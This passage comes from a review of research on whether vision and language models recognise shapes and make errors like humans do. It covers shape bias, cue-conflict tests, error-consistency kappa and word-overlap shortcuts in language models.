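The first objection is hard to dispute, because the original texture pictures for man-made objects consisted of many copies of the object, so an image with "clock texture" can contain recognisable parts of clocks. Kim and colleagues also compared how well networks recognised each category in cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue was related to accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that shape-cue accuracy reflects local contours more than overall form. Accuracy on the texture cue was also related to accuracy on pictures that show only shape, as one would expect if the texture cue contained shape information.

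There is also evidence for the second objection. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 models on a version of the images with the background texture masked out. Shape bias, adjusted for accuracy, rose consistently. For ordinary networks, the masking raised it about as much as training on stylised images did. Some of the increase may reflect better shape recognition, since an outline is easier to see against an empty background. But the models hadn't changed, so the score depends on how much of the picture the texture covers.

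The effect of the icons is less certain. Burgert and colleagues used written category names, but with different images, so their experiment doesn't isolate the icons. A survey by Kim and colleagues suggests another reason for the high human score. People asked to name both cues in the cue-conflict images got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They may therefore follow shape partly because they often can't tell what the texture is. This would also help explain why participants in the original study still had a substantial shape bias when told to go by texture.

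### Disrupting one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a simpler question: how much accuracy does an observer lose when one cue is disrupted? They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

1. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
2. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
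3. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
4. To remove colour, they turned the picture grey.

Each of the twenty human participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 ms. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
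|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (a compact CNN) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| DeiT (a transformer trained on labels) | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy the most for every observer. The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape and isn't inherently biased towards texture.

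The 2019 experiment can show a texture bias and the 2025 experiment none, because the first measures whether a model prefers texture to shape and the second measures how much its accuracy depends on texture. Suppose a classifier uses texture whenever an image has it and shape otherwise. It would always choose the texture category on cue-conflict images, so its shape bias would be zero, but it would lose no accuracy on photographs without texture.

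The two studies may also partly describe the same behaviour in different words. Burgert and colleagues count an ear or a wheel as local shape, but style transfer can include such a fragment in what the 2019 study called texture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the models in the 2019 study were relying on local shape.

The study's ranking of the cues is open to doubt because the alterations differ in strength. By its measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid destroys over 80% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter removes only about half of the texture. Shuffling also adds false edges between tiles. Comparing observers on the same pictures is safer. When texture was reduced, the standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost 2%.

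Much of the 2019 finding still holds. A standard ImageNet network relies on small local features much more than people do, and it also relies more on texture. "Texture" may not be the right name for all of these local features. The 2019 study also trained a ResNet-50 to go by shape, which already undermined the claim that CNNs are *inherently* biased towards texture.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on medical images, where it depended more on colour, and on aerial and satellite images, where it depended more on texture. Texture is a sensible cue for recognising a field from above, so relying on it isn't always a shortcut.

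### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the cue-conflict test with REFINED-BIAS, which shows only one cue at a time. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, with 300 pictures of each. The shape pictures show white contours on black, and the texture pictures show rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

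A network's shape sensitivity over $N$ shape pictures is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct label when the network ranks all its possible answers to picture $i$. A correct first choice counts as 1, a correct second choice as 1/2, and a label in hundredth place as 1/100. Texture sensitivity works the same way on the texture pictures, so a network can improve on both.

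| Training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .56 | .57 |
| With Stylized-ImageNet added | .73 | .51 |
| SimCLR (version 2) | .59 | .43 |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 3$ | .50 | .50 |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 5$ | .43 | .51 |
| A modern recipe that blends pictures | .85 | .68 |

The ranking of adversarially trained networks changes the most. They had some of the highest shape biases in the 2021 comparison, but here the one with the largest $\varepsilon$ is clearly worse than the ordinary network at recognising shapes. SimCLR's shape sensitivity is almost the same as the ordinary network's, while its texture sensitivity is much lower. The modern recipe improves both, which a ratio can't show. Small differences don't mean much, though, because two adversarially trained networks with nearly the same, very small $\varepsilon$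 (0.05 and 0.1) had shape sensitivities of .67 and .51.

The ranking of larger models changes too. OpenCLIP models show no clear preference across the cue-conflict images but consistently prefer shape on REFINED-BIAS. Swin and CMT, two transformers designed to combine nearby details better, have higher shape sensitivity than a standard vision transformer, but this advantage doesn't appear in their shape bias scores.

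The case for the new test is partly circular, because Kim and colleagues judged it by whether it gave the results they expected, such as adversarial training favouring neither shape nor texture. The method of Burgert and colleagues fails the same check, but the expectations could be wrong. The results also depend on the choice of categories. When the categories had less distinctive shapes and textures, the expected preferences for shape were no longer statistically significant.

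REFINED-BIAS can't show which cue a model follows when two cues conflict, because each picture contains only one. Recognising a contour drawing also doesn't prove that a model uses the whole shape, because one distinctive part of the outline might be enough.

### The same pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a model can't solve by recognising single pieces. They used a diffusion model to make pictures from 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, when rearranged. At each step, the diffusion model computed one correction to make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another to make the second look more like an elephant, and the researchers combined the two.

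A classifier that only counted what was in the pieces would have to give both pictures the same answer. The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animals, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right.

SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned images, solved 56 of the 72 pairs. A vision transformer of the same size trained on labels solved only 17, although the two are about equally accurate on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%). The mid-sized version of DINOv2, which learns without labels or captions, solved 44, and ResNet-50 solved 12. The best models did nearly as well as people.

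BagNet, which uses only small squares of the image, solved between one and four pairs, depending on the size of the squares. This makes it less likely that models recognise the animals from the places where neighbouring pieces meet.

Across the 86 models, the correlation between anagram score and shape bias was .64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images, adversarial training, and keeping only a layer's strongest activations all raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on anagram scores. The stylised-image result seems to contradict the higher shape sensitivity in the table above. Such training may help a network recognise contours without helping it relate distant parts of an object, which could explain this.

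DINOv2 relates distant parts of an image. DINOv2's anagram score dropped sharply when Doshi and colleagues restricted each patch in a middle layer to information from patches at most two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones.

ResNet-50's low score may partly reflect the style of the anagrams, which look like paintings. A network trained only on ImageNet photographs may recognise paintings poorly however their parts are arranged. But style can't fully explain the score, because even in its last layer, ResNet-50 represented a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces as more alike than two wolves made of different pieces. EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model trained on captions, represented the two wolves as more alike.

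### Shapes hidden in scenes

Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2024) built a harder test for vision-language models, called IllusionBench. In its pictures, the elements of a scene, such as the buildings of a medieval village, together form the shape of an object, a logo or an icon. People recognised 95.6% of the objects in a sample of the pictures. The researchers tested each model only on shapes it could name when they appeared alone.

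Most models still found only 10 to 30% of the hidden shapes, and nearly all were better at naming the scene. Solved examples in the prompt didn't help much. Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with people's scores, because people first received instructions and several worked examples.

CLIP could learn the task. A simple classifier on top of the frozen network reached at most 22% on scenes it hadn't trained on, but retraining the whole network raised this to 73%. As with Stylized-ImageNet, the training pictures combined each shape with several different scenes, so the network couldn't infer the label from the scene alone.

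Lu and colleagues later tested newer models on the object pictures. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 21% of the shapes, GPT-4o 15% and Llama 4 Scout 12%, despite a prompt to look for a shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 found 9%. Lu and colleagues' own networks, trained with simulated visual development from birth to adulthood, did better than all of these, which suggests that their high shape bias reflects more than a loss of texture.

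No IllusionBench scores for models released in 2026 seem to have appeared, so these figures may badly understate what current models can do. Tests of models from 2025 give only indirect evidence. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), people scored at least 24% higher than every model tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, on visual illusions and anomalies. However, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 88% of the questions about motion illusions without seeing the pictures, so some of the questions hardly test vision. *Shape vs. Context* (2026) used images that changed gradually from one Japanese character to another. People's answers shifted smoothly from the first character to the second, but GPT-5.1's answers moved back towards the first at the end of the range, where the second should have been clearest.

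### Do the claims about scale and objective still hold?

Shape bias is still useful for comparing which cue models prefer when shape and texture conflict, and Doshi and colleagues defend it on those grounds. Neither the anagrams nor REFINED-BIAS measures this preference. *The Shape of Events* (2026) still uses the cue-conflict images, along with tests on pictures without colour or texture and on pictures with shuffled or rotated patches.

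Good evidence supports the finding that training details matter even when the photographs stay the same. After local shapes in the test pictures were disrupted, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy with modern training, up from 28% without it. Burgert and colleagues, who disrupted the shapes by shuffling the pictures, caution that some modern recipes alter training pictures in similar ways. But similar recipes also improved the recognition of clean contours on REFINED-BIAS, so familiarity with shuffled pictures can't fully explain the gain.

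The claim about adversarial training needs the most revision. Adversarial training raises shape bias and error consistency, but neither REFINED-BIAS nor the anagrams show a matching improvement in shape recognition. The networks' errors must have become more human-like for some other reason, perhaps because the networks ignore faint patterns that people can't see.

Captions don't seem to be necessary for recognising whole shapes. DINOv2 was trained without them and does well on the anagrams, and DeiT, which was trained on labels, comes within three points of CLIP when local shape is disrupted. The models that did best on the anagrams were trained on far more varied images than an ordinary ImageNet network, but they also had different objectives, so the anagram results can't separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. None of these studies tested ViT-22B. Its shape bias of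 87% after training on four billion images shows that it usually classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict, but it could have reached that score without recognising whole shapes as people do.

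## How much of the error consistency gap with humans is real?

Most of the gap in error consistency between people and vision models appears to be real. Part of the gap comes from kappa itself, because two observers with different accuracies can't reach a high kappa even if they find the same images hard. Many published differences between models are too small for the data to confirm. In 2026, four commercial models reached the human level on a small set of silhouettes, but newer models from one of the same companies did not.

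### How unequal accuracy limits kappa

In the earlier example, the model is 80% accurate and the person is 90% accurate. They agree most if the model misses every image the person misses. The model then misses another 10% of the images, which the person gets right, so the two agree on at most 90%. The agreement expected by chance is 74%, so the maximum kappa is (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.62.

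For any two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the maximum is

$$\kappa_{\max} = 1 - \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The table applies this to a person who recognises 72% of the images, the human average on the model-vs-human benchmark.

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|
| 40% | .41 |
| 60% | .74 |
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 80% | .78 |
| 90% | .44 |
| 95% | .24 |
| 100% | 0 |

A model that never fails has a kappa of 0 with any person who does, because it has no errors to share.

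ViT-22B has an accuracy of 80% and a kappa of .26, a third of the maximum in the table. By these averages, unequal accuracy explains little of its gap with people. But the benchmark calculates kappa for each condition (one distortion at one strength) and then averages, and accuracies can differ much more in a single condition than overall. The checkerboard images in LAION-C, another benchmark, are an extreme case. The average person recognised 53.1% of them and the best model 98.6%, which limits kappa to about .03.

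Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found many comparisons between models and humans in which the accuracies differ so much that kappa has to be low. Two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a model, so we should expect a higher kappa between people. Leaving out the worst conditions wouldn't solve the problem, because those conditions differ from model to model and the models would no longer be tested on the same ones.

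Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, examined the effect on line drawings, which people recognise well and standard ImageNet networks recognise badly. Pairs of observers with very different accuracies had a low kappa, as the arithmetic requires. If the accuracies differ by $d$, then whatever their level,

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

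A 50-point difference in accuracy therefore limits kappa to at most .20. Qian and colleagues conclude that unequal accuracy accounts for at least part of the low kappa between people and networks in the early studies.

They also suggest that it could explain why training on more images seemed to make models' errors more like people's. Models trained on more images came closer to people's accuracy on distorted pictures, which raises the limit on kappa. This fits the 2021 finding that accuracy predicts kappa almost perfectly on the five image sets where people are still more accurate than models. If so, the rise in kappa on those sets is weaker evidence that the models adopted a more humanlike strategy.

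Accuracy can't explain every increase, though. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's kappa even though it moved the network's accuracy further from the human level.

### Kappa as a share of copied answers

Klein and colleagues also give kappa a more intuitive interpretation. Suppose a model copies whether a person was right or wrong on some share of the images. On the rest, it is right or wrong independently of the person, but with the same accuracy. They prove that kappa then equals the share of images on which the model copies the person.

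Kappa is easier to interpret as the share of results one observer would have had to copy from another to be this similar, though no model really copies people. The average kappa between two people on model-vs-human is .43, equivalent to one copying 43% of the other's results. The blurred OpenCLIP model has about the same accuracy as people and a kappa of .37 with people, equivalent to copying 37%.

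This interpretation needs a correction when the accuracies differ. If the person's accuracy is $h$, the model's is $m$, and the model copies a share $p_{\text{copy}}$, the formula of Klein and colleagues becomes

$$\kappa = p_{\text{copy}} \cdot \frac{2h(1-h)}{h + m - 2hm}$$

Suppose a person is right on 75% of the images and the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on 40% of them. If the model gets all the other images right, its accuracy is 90% and kappa is .50. If it gets them all wrong, its accuracy is 30% and kappa is .25. The model copies equally often in both cases, but kappa is twice as high when the model is more accurate.

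Here kappa understates the weak model's similarity to humans and overstates the strong model's. The limit still applies to the strong model, which couldn't have copied more than 40% of the human responses and still been 90% accurate.

If the person is right on exactly half the images, the fraction in the formula equals 1, and kappa is .40 for both models. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models of different accuracies on images that people get right about half the time, but most existing image sets weren't designed this way.

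### How precise are the published values?

Until recently, most studies reported kappa without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping. With 400 images, for example, they draw 400 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting values form a confidence interval.

In simulations with a true kappa of .5, 400 images gave a confidence interval for kappa about .2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in the 2021 study. Halving that width takes about four times as many images. Intervals are even wider when observers get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. With few images, their estimated kappa also tends to fall below the true value, because some random draws contain no errors or only errors, and these count as a kappa of 0.

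A single condition in model-vs-human has 160 to 640 images, so its kappa is very uncertain, but the average over all 17 datasets is more stable. When Klein and colleagues recalculated the averages for the 52 models of the 2021 study, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than any model was with people.

The ranking of the models is less secure. Every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, even CLIP's. To see how much the ranking depends on the particular images, Klein and colleagues compared it with the rankings from 10,000 random draws. The average Kendall's tau was .88. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 94% of the pairs kept their order. (The paper gives 88%, which doesn't follow from its own definition.) So a model near the top probably does make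 more human-like errors than one near the bottom, but a difference of .01 or .02 in error consistency between two models means little.

Two models may differ in how human-like they are even if their intervals overlap. All the models saw the same images, so an unusual draw of images tends to raise or lower their scores together. Calculating the difference between two models' scores on each draw would therefore be more sensitive than comparing their separate intervals.

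This method resamples images rather than people, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of human observers. Most of the benchmark's image sets have only four observers, and a different four might produce a different human ceiling.

The Brain-Score benchmark uses the same human responses as part of its behavioural score. It doesn't store the models' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues simulated them, assuming an accuracy for each model that was consistent with its published score. CLIP remained first on error consistency, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

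Klein and colleagues recommend that future experiments use at least 1,000 trials per observer and keep accuracy around 75%, and never above 90%. Kappa would be easiest to interpret at 50% accuracy, but participants stay motivated when they usually succeed, and at 75% they still make enough errors to compare.

### How high can kappa go?

If unequal accuracy limits kappa, a model can't get the best possible score for both accuracy and kappa on model-vs-human. Wolff and colleagues calculated the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations where a model can't improve one score without lowering the other.

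For a model with accuracy $p$ and a person with accuracy $q$, they write kappa as

$$\kappa = \frac{2(r - pq)}{p + q - 2pq}$$

where $r$ is the share of images that both get right. Once the accuracies are fixed, only $r$ can change, so the best strategy is to be right on the images that people tend to get right. In each condition, Wolff and colleagues did the following:

1. Fix the number of images the imaginary model gets right.
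2. Score each image by how much a right answer to it would raise the average kappa with the human observers.
3. Mark the highest-scoring images as right and the others as wrong.
4. Repeat this for every possible number of right answers.

They then combined the results across conditions as the benchmark does. The highest possible kappa peaks at .674, at an accuracy of 67%, and falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that is much more accurate than people will therefore score low however it recognises the images.

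The maximum is well above the average of .43 between two people. This is possible because people share only some of their errors. Suppose that, out of ten images, one person misses the first three and another misses the second, third and fourth. Kappa between them is .52. A model that misses only the two images they both miss, the second and third, has a kappa of .74 with each of them.

The model in this example is also more accurate than either person. Wolff and colleagues argue that a model with superhuman accuracy must be using features that people don't use, which should make its errors less like theirs. That seems likely when the difference in accuracy is very large. But a model could do slightly better than people by using the same features more reliably, for instance without lapses of attention, and its kappa could then go up.

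A kappa of .674 isn't a realistic target. The imaginary model had access to the answers of the particular people in the experiment, so it could match their accidental mistakes as well as their mistakes on images they found hard. Real models are far below the frontier, and the trade-off with accuracy can't explain that gap.

### Do images of equal difficulty give the same picture?

A single human ceiling also hides large differences between conditions. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed model-vs-human by grouping the conditions according to how hard people found them. Blur and low contrast have different scales of strength, but human accuracy gives them a common one:

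$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average scores on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation of the undistorted scores. Each score is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so 73% accuracy gives 1 and 95% gives about 3. If people average 3 on undistorted images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and average 1 on a distorted set, that set's Δ is −4.

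The conditions fell into four groups, from nearly undistorted to extreme. In the extreme group, people were at chance level and kappa between them was also much lower, so a low kappa between a person and a model says nothing about the model there. (The benchmark's standard averages leave out conditions in which people score below 20%, which removes much of this problem.)

Xu and colleagues found no model that came close to the human ceiling overall on images that people could still recognise. Vision-language models were most consistently the best. People's patterns of confusion depended more on how hard the images were than on the kind of distortion, so averaging over all strengths of one distortion mixes images that people handle quite differently.

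Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers give the same *wrong* answer when both are wrong, which kappa does not capture. Under mild distortion, several models matched a person's wrong answers almost as often as another person did, even though the models and people failed on different images overall.

### A comparison that doesn't depend on accuracy

Qian and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of accuracy altogether by comparing how strongly two observers lean towards an answer instead of whether the answer is right. For example, two networks that separate cats from dogs may both classify a picture as a cat, one by a wide margin and the other narrowly. The underlying quantity, which runs from clearly cat to clearly dog, is called the decision variable. The correlation between two observers' decision variables shows whether they find the same pictures clear and the same pictures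 doubtful.

The researchers used recordings from V4 and IT, two brain areas involved in object recognition, in two macaques that had looked at 3,200 pictures in eight categories. For each pair of categories, they trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the brain activity that best separated the two. Each picture's position along that direction was the monkey's decision variable. They did the same with the last layer before the output in each of 43 networks trained on ImageNet, and corrected the correlations for measurement noise.

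The correlation between the two monkeys was .57, compared with an average of .29 between a network and a monkey. The gap was similarly large for kappa, a measure designed to be independent of accuracy. On the same pictures, kappa was .22 between the monkeys and .13 between networks and monkeys.

The effects of data and objective were less encouraging than in the studies using kappa. Thirteen models trained on larger datasets, including BiT-M, Noisy Student and CLIP, averaged only .24, and adversarially trained networks averaged .27. Among the 43 ImageNet networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −.70).

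These results come from brain recordings of monkeys that weren't classifying anything, and the pictures may have mattered less to them than they would to people. There were only two animals, although recordings from a third, in another dataset, showed the same trend with ImageNet accuracy. The study is evidence that a gap exists, but it can't show how much of the benchmark's gap between people and models would remain if their accuracies were equal.

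### Why do models share each other's errors?

Networks in the early studies agreed with one another more than people agreed with each other. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to shortcuts learned from the same photographs, but their evidence was mixed. On line drawings, two networks with different architectures, both trained on ImageNet, shared far more errors than two ResNet-50 networks trained on different sets of images, but on silhouettes the two pairs had almost the same kappa.

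Qian and colleagues propose that another cause is how the experiments convert an ImageNet network's 1,000 outputs to 16 answers, which is by averaging the probabilities of related categories. On line drawings, this conversion made networks choose some answers far too often and others hardly ever. If two networks almost never answer "knife", they will both miss nearly all the knives, and kappa between them rises even if they process the pictures differently.

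To test this, the researchers replaced the conversion with a classifier trained on each network's last layer before the output. Accuracy on the line drawings rose, the answers spread more evenly over the categories, and kappa between networks fell significantly. On the monkey pictures, where they used trained classifiers from the start, average kappa between networks was .23, almost the same as the .22 between the two monkeys.

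The two groups disagree about which method is fairer. Geirhos and colleagues consider the original conversion the optimal way to get 16 answers from an ImageNet network. Another argument for using it in comparisons with people's choices is that it tests the decisions the network learned to make, whereas a newly trained classifier can find information the network wouldn't have used. But a high kappa between networks may come partly from the conversion.

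The conversion can't easily explain the whole pattern, because it was the same for both pairs of networks on line drawings, yet one pair shared far more errors than the other. Training on stylised photographs may have changed which answers ResNet-50 overused, or raised its accuracy on line drawings and so lowered the limit on kappa. The silhouette result would make sense if networks overuse the same answers on black shapes whatever images they were trained on, though nobody seems to have tested this. Shared shortcuts are still a plausible explanation, but the agreement between networks is weaker evidence for them than it first appeared.

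### The 2026 silhouette results

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including commercial ones from 2025 and 2026, to study Gestalt grouping, the way human vision organises separate parts into wholes. One of its four tasks was to recognise 80 of the black silhouettes from the 2019 cue-conflict study, for which ten people's answers were already available. Only this task had enough human data to calculate kappa.

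| Observer | Accuracy | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | .489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | .589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | .536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | .510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | .493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | .453 |
| DINOv2 | 80.0% | .441 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | .389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | .365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | .329 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | .315 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people. Thirty of those 34 had a kappa below the human ceiling, and their median kappa was 78% of the ceiling. The other four, at the top of the table, reached or passed it. No model came close to the ceiling in the 2021 comparison or in the reanalysis by Xu and colleagues, although those results cover many more kinds of image.

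The main reason for caution is the small number of images, 80. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, and their simulated interval was about .2 wide with 400 images. With 80, it would be more than twice as wide, although scoring each model against ten people may narrow it somewhat. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds the ceiling by only .10, and its interval includes the ceiling, so Athreya and Malladi claim only that it matches people. With 45 models scored on such a noisy test, the highest scores are probably partly luck. Luck may explain why Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored so much lower than 4.6, but changes in their training could also have made their errors less human.

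The models and people were also scored differently, but this made little difference to the results. The researchers scored each model against the average of all ten people, while the ceiling of .489 is the average kappa between pairs of individuals. An average is less erratic than one person, so it could be easier to match. When Athreya and Malladi scored each person against the average of the other nine, the mean kappa was .487, practically the same as the ceiling. Scoring the models against each person separately would have changed their kappas by at most .013.

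This check answers the objection fairly well. But a kappa at the ceiling only means that a model resembles people about as much as they resemble one another on average. Agreement between people varied widely, with kappa for individual pairs ranging from .150 to .812. The most typical person scored .616 against the average of the others, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6.

Athreya and Malladi also argue that accuracy leaves kappa free to vary, because kappa depends on whether a model fails on the images that people find hard. They show that it can be written as

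$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(m, p)}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $m$ records whether the model is right on each image, $p$ is the share of people who are right, and Cov is the covariance, which is high when the two rise and fall together. The formula is correct, but the claim is too strong. A model that gets nearly every image right has little room for its results to vary with people's, so the covariance has to be small.

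At the accuracies in this study, the limit on kappa is still fairly high. Against one person of average accuracy, GPT-5.4-Pro could reach about .62 and SigLIP about .66. SigLIP's high accuracy therefore doesn't explain its kappa of .365. Three of the four leading models were within six points of people's accuracy, where the limit matters least.

Silhouettes are also a favourable test for models, since they are one of the five image sets on which models were already catching up with people by 2021. The result doesn't show that the same models would match people's errors on noisy or low-contrast photographs, where the most accurate models of 2021 had no higher kappa than the rest.

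Human-like errors on silhouettes also did not carry over to the other tasks. In one task, the models saw three objects and had to pick the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same choice as most people 40% of the time, barely more than the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the same position.

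## Do language models rely less on shortcuts as pretraining grows?

Language models with more pretraining rely less on surface rules when they learn a new task, but they usually still need a few training examples in which the surface rule fails. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict hidden or upcoming words in a large body of text.) Models rely much less on the best-studied shortcut, judging by word overlap, than they did in 2019, but other shortcuts have lasted. Larger models pick up accidental cues in a prompt about as readily as smaller ones, or more so, and an early reasoning model still did better when the right answer was likely text. Most of this evidence comes from models released before 2025.

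### A surface rule against a grammatical rule

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built the closest counterpart in text to the cue-conflict experiment. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, to sort sentences into two classes. Two rules fitted the training sentences equally well, one based on a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other on a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 tasks.

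In one task, the training sentences look like this:

- **Class 1:** "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase."
- **Class 0:** "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase."

The class 1 sentence has a main verb in "-ing" and contains "the", while the class 0 sentence has neither. In the test sentences, the two rules give different labels. "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has a main verb in "-ing" but no "the", so it belongs to class 1 by the grammatical rule and class 0 by the surface rule. The test sentences are also structured differently from the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by memorising a template.

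The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels. It ranges from −1, if the model always follows the surface rule, to 1, if it always follows grammar. If a model gives both answers equally often and follows grammar on a share $a$ of the test sentences, its score is $2a - 1$, so following grammar on 75% of them gives 0.5. Unlike shape bias, this score counts every answer, but a score near 0 can mean either that the model mixes rules or that it is guessing.

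Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also included the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. Before the main test, they checked whether each model could learn each feature when no other feature predicted the class. Most models could, even with very little pretraining, although they needed about 100 million words to learn two of the grammatical features.

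Models that could detect a grammatical feature did not necessarily rely on it. When a grammatical rule and a surface rule both fitted the training data perfectly, models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly used the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base tended to use the grammatical rule, and it still used the surface rule much of the time.

The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones where the rules give different labels, and used the label from the grammatical rule.

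| Words of pretraining | Share of such sentences at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | often none, otherwise about 0.1% |

Of 10,000 training sentences, 0.1% is only ten, so more pretraining made it much easier to train the models out of a shortcut, even where they still preferred it at the start. Hermann and colleagues had found something similar in vision, where texture-biased networks carried plenty of information about shape. In both cases the models could detect the intended feature but used another.

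The preference also depended on the surface feature. The models rarely relied on sentence length, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the", even though that word predicted the class perfectly.

These models differ in more than the amount of training text. The twelve new models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa-base, which came from another group, was also trained on news and other web pages. Network size could also differ between the text collections. The jump between 1 billion and 30 billion words may therefore be partly due to text variety or network size, and only one model was trained on 30 billion words.

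### Word overlap in inference tasks

The longest-running test of shortcut use in language models uses natural language inference. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The usual training set is MNLI, which has about 393,000 pairs that crowd workers helped to write.

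McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so training on MNLI does little to discourage it. About half of the 261 have "not" or a similar word only in the premise, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

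Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs made from templates. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. HANS covers three versions of the rule, each narrower than the one before:

| A premise entails… | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| anything made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
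| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, of which only BERT had been pretrained on a large body of text. All four did well on ordinary MNLI pairs and were nearly always right on HANS when the answer was entailment. When the answer was not entailment, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did better than the others on two of the three types of HANS pairs but was still far below chance. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

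People find HANS fairly hard too. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it wasn't (77%), so they weren't making the mistakes that the overlap rule produces.

BERT probably failed because training on MNLI hadn't taught it that the difference between subjects and objects matters for inference. It could probably tell the two apart, since it had done well on grammatical tests that require this. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of the size of MNLI, to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. Geirhos and colleagues saw much the same thing when they trained ResNet-50 on stylised photographs.

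The extra training data could also create a new shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers left some kinds of pair out of this data, including passive premises that do entail the hypothesis. BERT then scored 0% on those pairs. It had seen many passive premises labeled "not entailed" and had presumably learned to associate passive premises with that answer.

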